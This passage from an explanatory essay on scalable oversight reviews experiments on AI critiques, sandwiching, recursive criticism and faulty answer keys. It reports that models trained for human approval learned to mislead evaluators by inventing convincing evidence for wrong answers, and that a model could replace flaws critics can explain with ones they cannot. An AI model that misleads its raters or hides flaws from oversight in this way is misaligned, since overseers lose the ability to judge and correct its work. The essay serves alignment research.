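The method favours critiques because a person checks them. A model can offer a low-confidence objection, and the person will discard it if it is wrong. This may be why the critique-discriminator gap was negative for addition and the reading questions, though it was positive for the logic puzzles. On summaries, the gap was positive despite this advantage. Showing people eight critiques of each answer instead of one raised *C*, but *C* still seemed to be lower than *D*.

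Part of the gap may come from guesses about who wrote an answer rather than from unexplained flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could learn to recognise particular contractors' writing styles and guess that some of them write more flawed answers. Such a guess would raise *D*, but no critique could or should mention it.

The gap matters because a developer who trains a model on assisted verdicts penalises only the flaws that critiques expose. The model can then earn a higher reward by replacing flaws the critic can explain with flaws it cannot. In another test, the researchers used critiques to select the best answer from increasingly large sets. Selecting from four answers worked better than selecting from two, but selecting from eight was possibly worse than selecting from four. The results are noisy, but they suggest that critiques may become a less reliable guide when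 selection relies on them more heavily.

### What training for approval does to raters

None of the models in the 2022 experiment was trained with reinforcement learning, so training had not yet pushed their answers or critiques towards whatever persuades people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on answers. One model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choice. Another wrote short programs. The researchers trained each with reinforcement learning, then had people judge its work from before and after the training without knowing which was which. The 35 evaluators in the reading task had three minutes per question. The ten students in the programming task had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

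| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general user preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, people's judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In all three cases, approval rose while correctness barely changed. Evaluators in the middle row ended up wrong more than half the time.

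Between 71% and 90% of evaluators became less accurate, depending on the task and reward, so the result does not come from a few gullible people. Carelessness does not explain it either, since evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs it wrote after training.

Training changed the answers themselves. Before training, the reading model often undermined its wrong answers, for example by starting to defend one option and ending by defending the other. Afterwards it argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. One evaluator approved a wrong answer because "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The programs became harder to read, yet wrong ones could still pass all the tests that evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded true correctness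 instead, the models misled people far less often, so the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The study shows that wrong answers become harder to recognise after this kind of training. It does not show that critiques would fail against such answers, because the evaluators had no critiques. The misleading summaries of 2022 are only a partial substitute for such answers, because the contractors who wrote them learned only after the experiment whether they had fooled raters. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, produces many versions and reinforces those that earn the most reward.

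Training could have the same effect on critics. A critic rewarded for raters' approval gains as much from a convincing objection to a sound answer as from a valid objection to a flawed one. OpenAI trained CriticGPT partly on such ratings, and it invented problems more often than people did. Even the 2022 critic, which was not trained to persuade, convinced raters often enough that about one in three of the critiques they added with its help was invalid. The premise that raters can tell good critiques from bad therefore has the least support of the four.

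### Testing the whole method with non-experts

Sandwiching tests all the premises together. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned it into an experiment. Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable results from the model without help from experts, who only score the outcome at the end.

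In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature. They are in the position of someone supervising a system that knows more than they do, except that an expert can tell them afterwards whether they succeeded. The aim is to find methods reliable enough to work the first time, without an expert's correction.

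Bowman and colleagues used two sets of four-option questions, with known answers in place of the experts. One set came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on specialised subjects. The other came from QuALITY, which tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes for each of these questions. They could ask a chat model anything they liked.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
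|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the best method without people. But the results for each task come from only four people, who each answered 100 questions per condition. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group for doing too well alone, with 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the story questions. They did this because the design needs people who know less than the model, but it also makes it harder to see cases in which the model fails to help. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which nobody supervising a more capable system could do. They seem to have learned little from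 this feedback, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

The teams were also overconfident. When the four participants' combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and suggest a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. People may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Participants who gave right answers had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for wrong answers. In a second set of data from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If careful questioning had produced the gains, one might expect right answers to follow longer conversations.

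A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain. Suppose a person knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest. A score of 57.2% alone then means that *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.572, so *k* is about 43%. If the person copies the model instead of guessing, and the model is right on 57.2% of those questions, the new score is:

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 76%

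The participants scored 75.4%. The match is probably misleadingly close, because the model was likely less accurate on questions that people did not know. Message counts are also indirect evidence, since people may have talked longer about harder questions.

If people gain only in this way, their advantage shrinks as models learn more. When the model's accuracy is *a*, the team beats the model by *k*(1 − *a*). For *k* = 43%, the team's advantage is 18 points when the model is right 57% of the time and four points when it is right 90% of the time. The advantage shrinks faster if the model first learns what people already know. In a later experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that people were unlikely to be able to answer, and people with the model scored slightly lower than the model alone.

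This explanation fits the story questions less well. The same calculation gives 72%, about five points below the actual score, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy. Participants said they asked the model for quotations and searched the story for terms it mentioned, so they could check its answers against a text. A rater of summaries can do the same, so the story questions are the more relevant of the two to critiques.

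### Critiques of critiques

If raters cannot judge a critique, another critique might help them. Xueru Wen and colleagues tested this with 32 graduates and sets of 64 multiple-choice exam questions. (Jiaxin Wen led the 2024 study of training for approval.) At the first level, people answered a question and showed their reasoning. At the second, a person read two such answers, wrote a critique comparing them and chose an option. At the third, another person read two of these critiques along with the original answers and did the same. The researchers added a fourth level on two of the five exams.

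| Level | English accuracy | English minutes | Maths accuracy | Maths minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 49.1% | 18.4 | 66.3% | 14.6 |
| Critique | 58.1% | 17.0 | 82.5% | 14.6 |
| Critique of critiques | 60.9% | 15.8 | 90.6% | 15.5 |
| One level higher | 67.2% | 14.2 | 93.8% | 14.1 |

Accuracy also rose from each level to the next on the other three exams. People at higher levels mostly took about the same time or less, although they had more to read.

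Accuracy should rise whenever more people work on a question, so the researchers also compared each level with a majority vote that took about as much total effort. Critiques of critiques scored between 0 and 4 points higher than a vote among people who had written critiques, with an average gain of 1.6 points across the five exams. Each exam had 64 questions, so 1.6 points is about one question. The rise from 60.9% to 67.2% at the highest level of the English exam is four questions, which is about one standard error (six points) for a score based on 64 questions.

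The times include only the work of the last person in the sequence. When people do all the work, one judgement at the highest level of the English exam also requires two people at each of the three levels below, which brings the total to nearly two hours of human time. The method would save human time only if a model did the lower levels.

The researchers also tested that arrangement on harder maths and English questions. A larger and a smaller version of the Qwen model wrote the answers and critiques, and people judged the results. The figures in brackets are the model's own accuracy in the work that people judged.

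| Task and model | People alone | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, smaller | 43.8% | 53.1% (46.1%) | 56.3% (47.7%) | 54.7% (50.8%) |
| Maths, larger | 43.8% | 68.8% (63.3%) | 70.3% (61.7%) | 65.6% (64.1%) |
| English, smaller | 34.4% | 59.4% (52.3%) | 67.2% (61.7%) | 64.1% (64.8%) |
| English, larger | 34.4% | 67.2% (65.6%) | 64.1% (65.6%) | 71.9% (68.0%) |

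People usually improved on the model's work, even though the model was better than they were at answering the questions. Their advantage over the model averaged about five points when they judged answers or critiques and two points when they judged critiques of critiques. That extra level of criticism did not reliably help, since accuracy fell in three of the four rows.

The choice of questions also favoured people, because the researchers left out any question that the model always got right or always got wrong. When a model is sometimes right, its two answers may disagree, which warns the person that something is wrong. People get no such warning when the model is consistently wrong, which is when oversight matters most. Tests without people suggest that the model's critiques would not have made up for the missing warning. When a mid-sized Qwen critic read two wrong answers, it reached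 the right answer only 1.1% of the time.

Still, the study provides the best available evidence that people can judge criticism of work they could not have done themselves. It does not settle whether they can do so for long answers and summaries, because it used exam questions, which have one right option that everyone involved is trying to find. Critics of a summary may disagree about whether it should include a detail, and adding more critics may only produce more opinions. The Qwen models also had no incentive to persuade the people who read their critiques.

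### When the answer key is wrong

Every experiment on critiques needs a referee, whether an expert, a majority vote or the person who planted the error. Once models surpass the referee, a right answer can count as a mistake. This has already happened in physics, though *scalable oversight* researchers used to discuss it as a future problem. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), which tested models on research problems in theoretical physics, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have got several problems wrong. The researchers and the experts they consulted then found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these, the model's answers turned out to be right, and it had failed only one problem in the main test.

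Errors in answer keys can be common. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports errors in 30 of the 50 questions in an expert-written test of condensed matter theory. Correcting the test raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 61% to 87%. In another set of expert-written physics questions, the researchers audited 98 questions with rejected answers and attributed 86 of the rejections to errors in the test and eight to the model.

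An answer key that works well for weak models can become useless for strong ones. Suppose the key is wrong on 10% of questions, whatever the model's answer. If a model is right 60% of the time, only about one in eight of the answers marked wrong is actually right. If it is right 98% of the time, about five in six are, so most of the apparent mistakes are errors in the key.

If the answer key in an experiment on critiques marked a right answer as wrong, a rater who accepted that answer would appear to over-rely on the model, and a critic that defended it would appear to mislead the rater. Rechecking every disagreement between the model and the key helps, but it cannot find errors that they share. Errors in the key are harder to find for long answers than for physics problems, because no calculation can show whether a summary has the right emphasis.

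### Two readings of the 2022 result

Saunders and colleagues call their result a proof of concept, and an optimistic reading is that they achieved it under poor conditions. The critic had only learned to imitate contractors, yet it helped raters find planted errors on a task that left little room for help. Critics have improved greatly since, and in FindTheFlaws the best model identified medical errors that a clinician overlooked. A critic can also be useful without exposing every flaw, because training will penalise a misleading kind of answer more often if the critic helps raters notice it more often.

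Critics may also find flaws that no person knows about. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. People cannot label examples of it, so no model can learn to recognise it from their labels. But a critic might discover it and explain it well enough for a programmer to confirm it. Similarly, experts in the physics tests could recognise an error in their own solutions once a model's answer had given them a reason to look.

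Sceptics can accept these results and still doubt that they carry over to more capable systems. The task was easy, which also made the critiques easy to check. Contractors planted errors that they could think of and describe, so finding those errors is weak evidence about how well critiques would help with flaws that a model can detect but not explain, or cannot detect at all. Better critics may also be more convincing when they are wrong. In recent experiments by Recchia and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues, people helped by a model often accepted its mistakes, even though the models had not been trained to persuade them.

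The physics experts were also unusually well equipped to check an objection because they knew the field, had solved the problems themselves and could work through the steps again. A rater who has not read the report behind a summary has none of these advantages.
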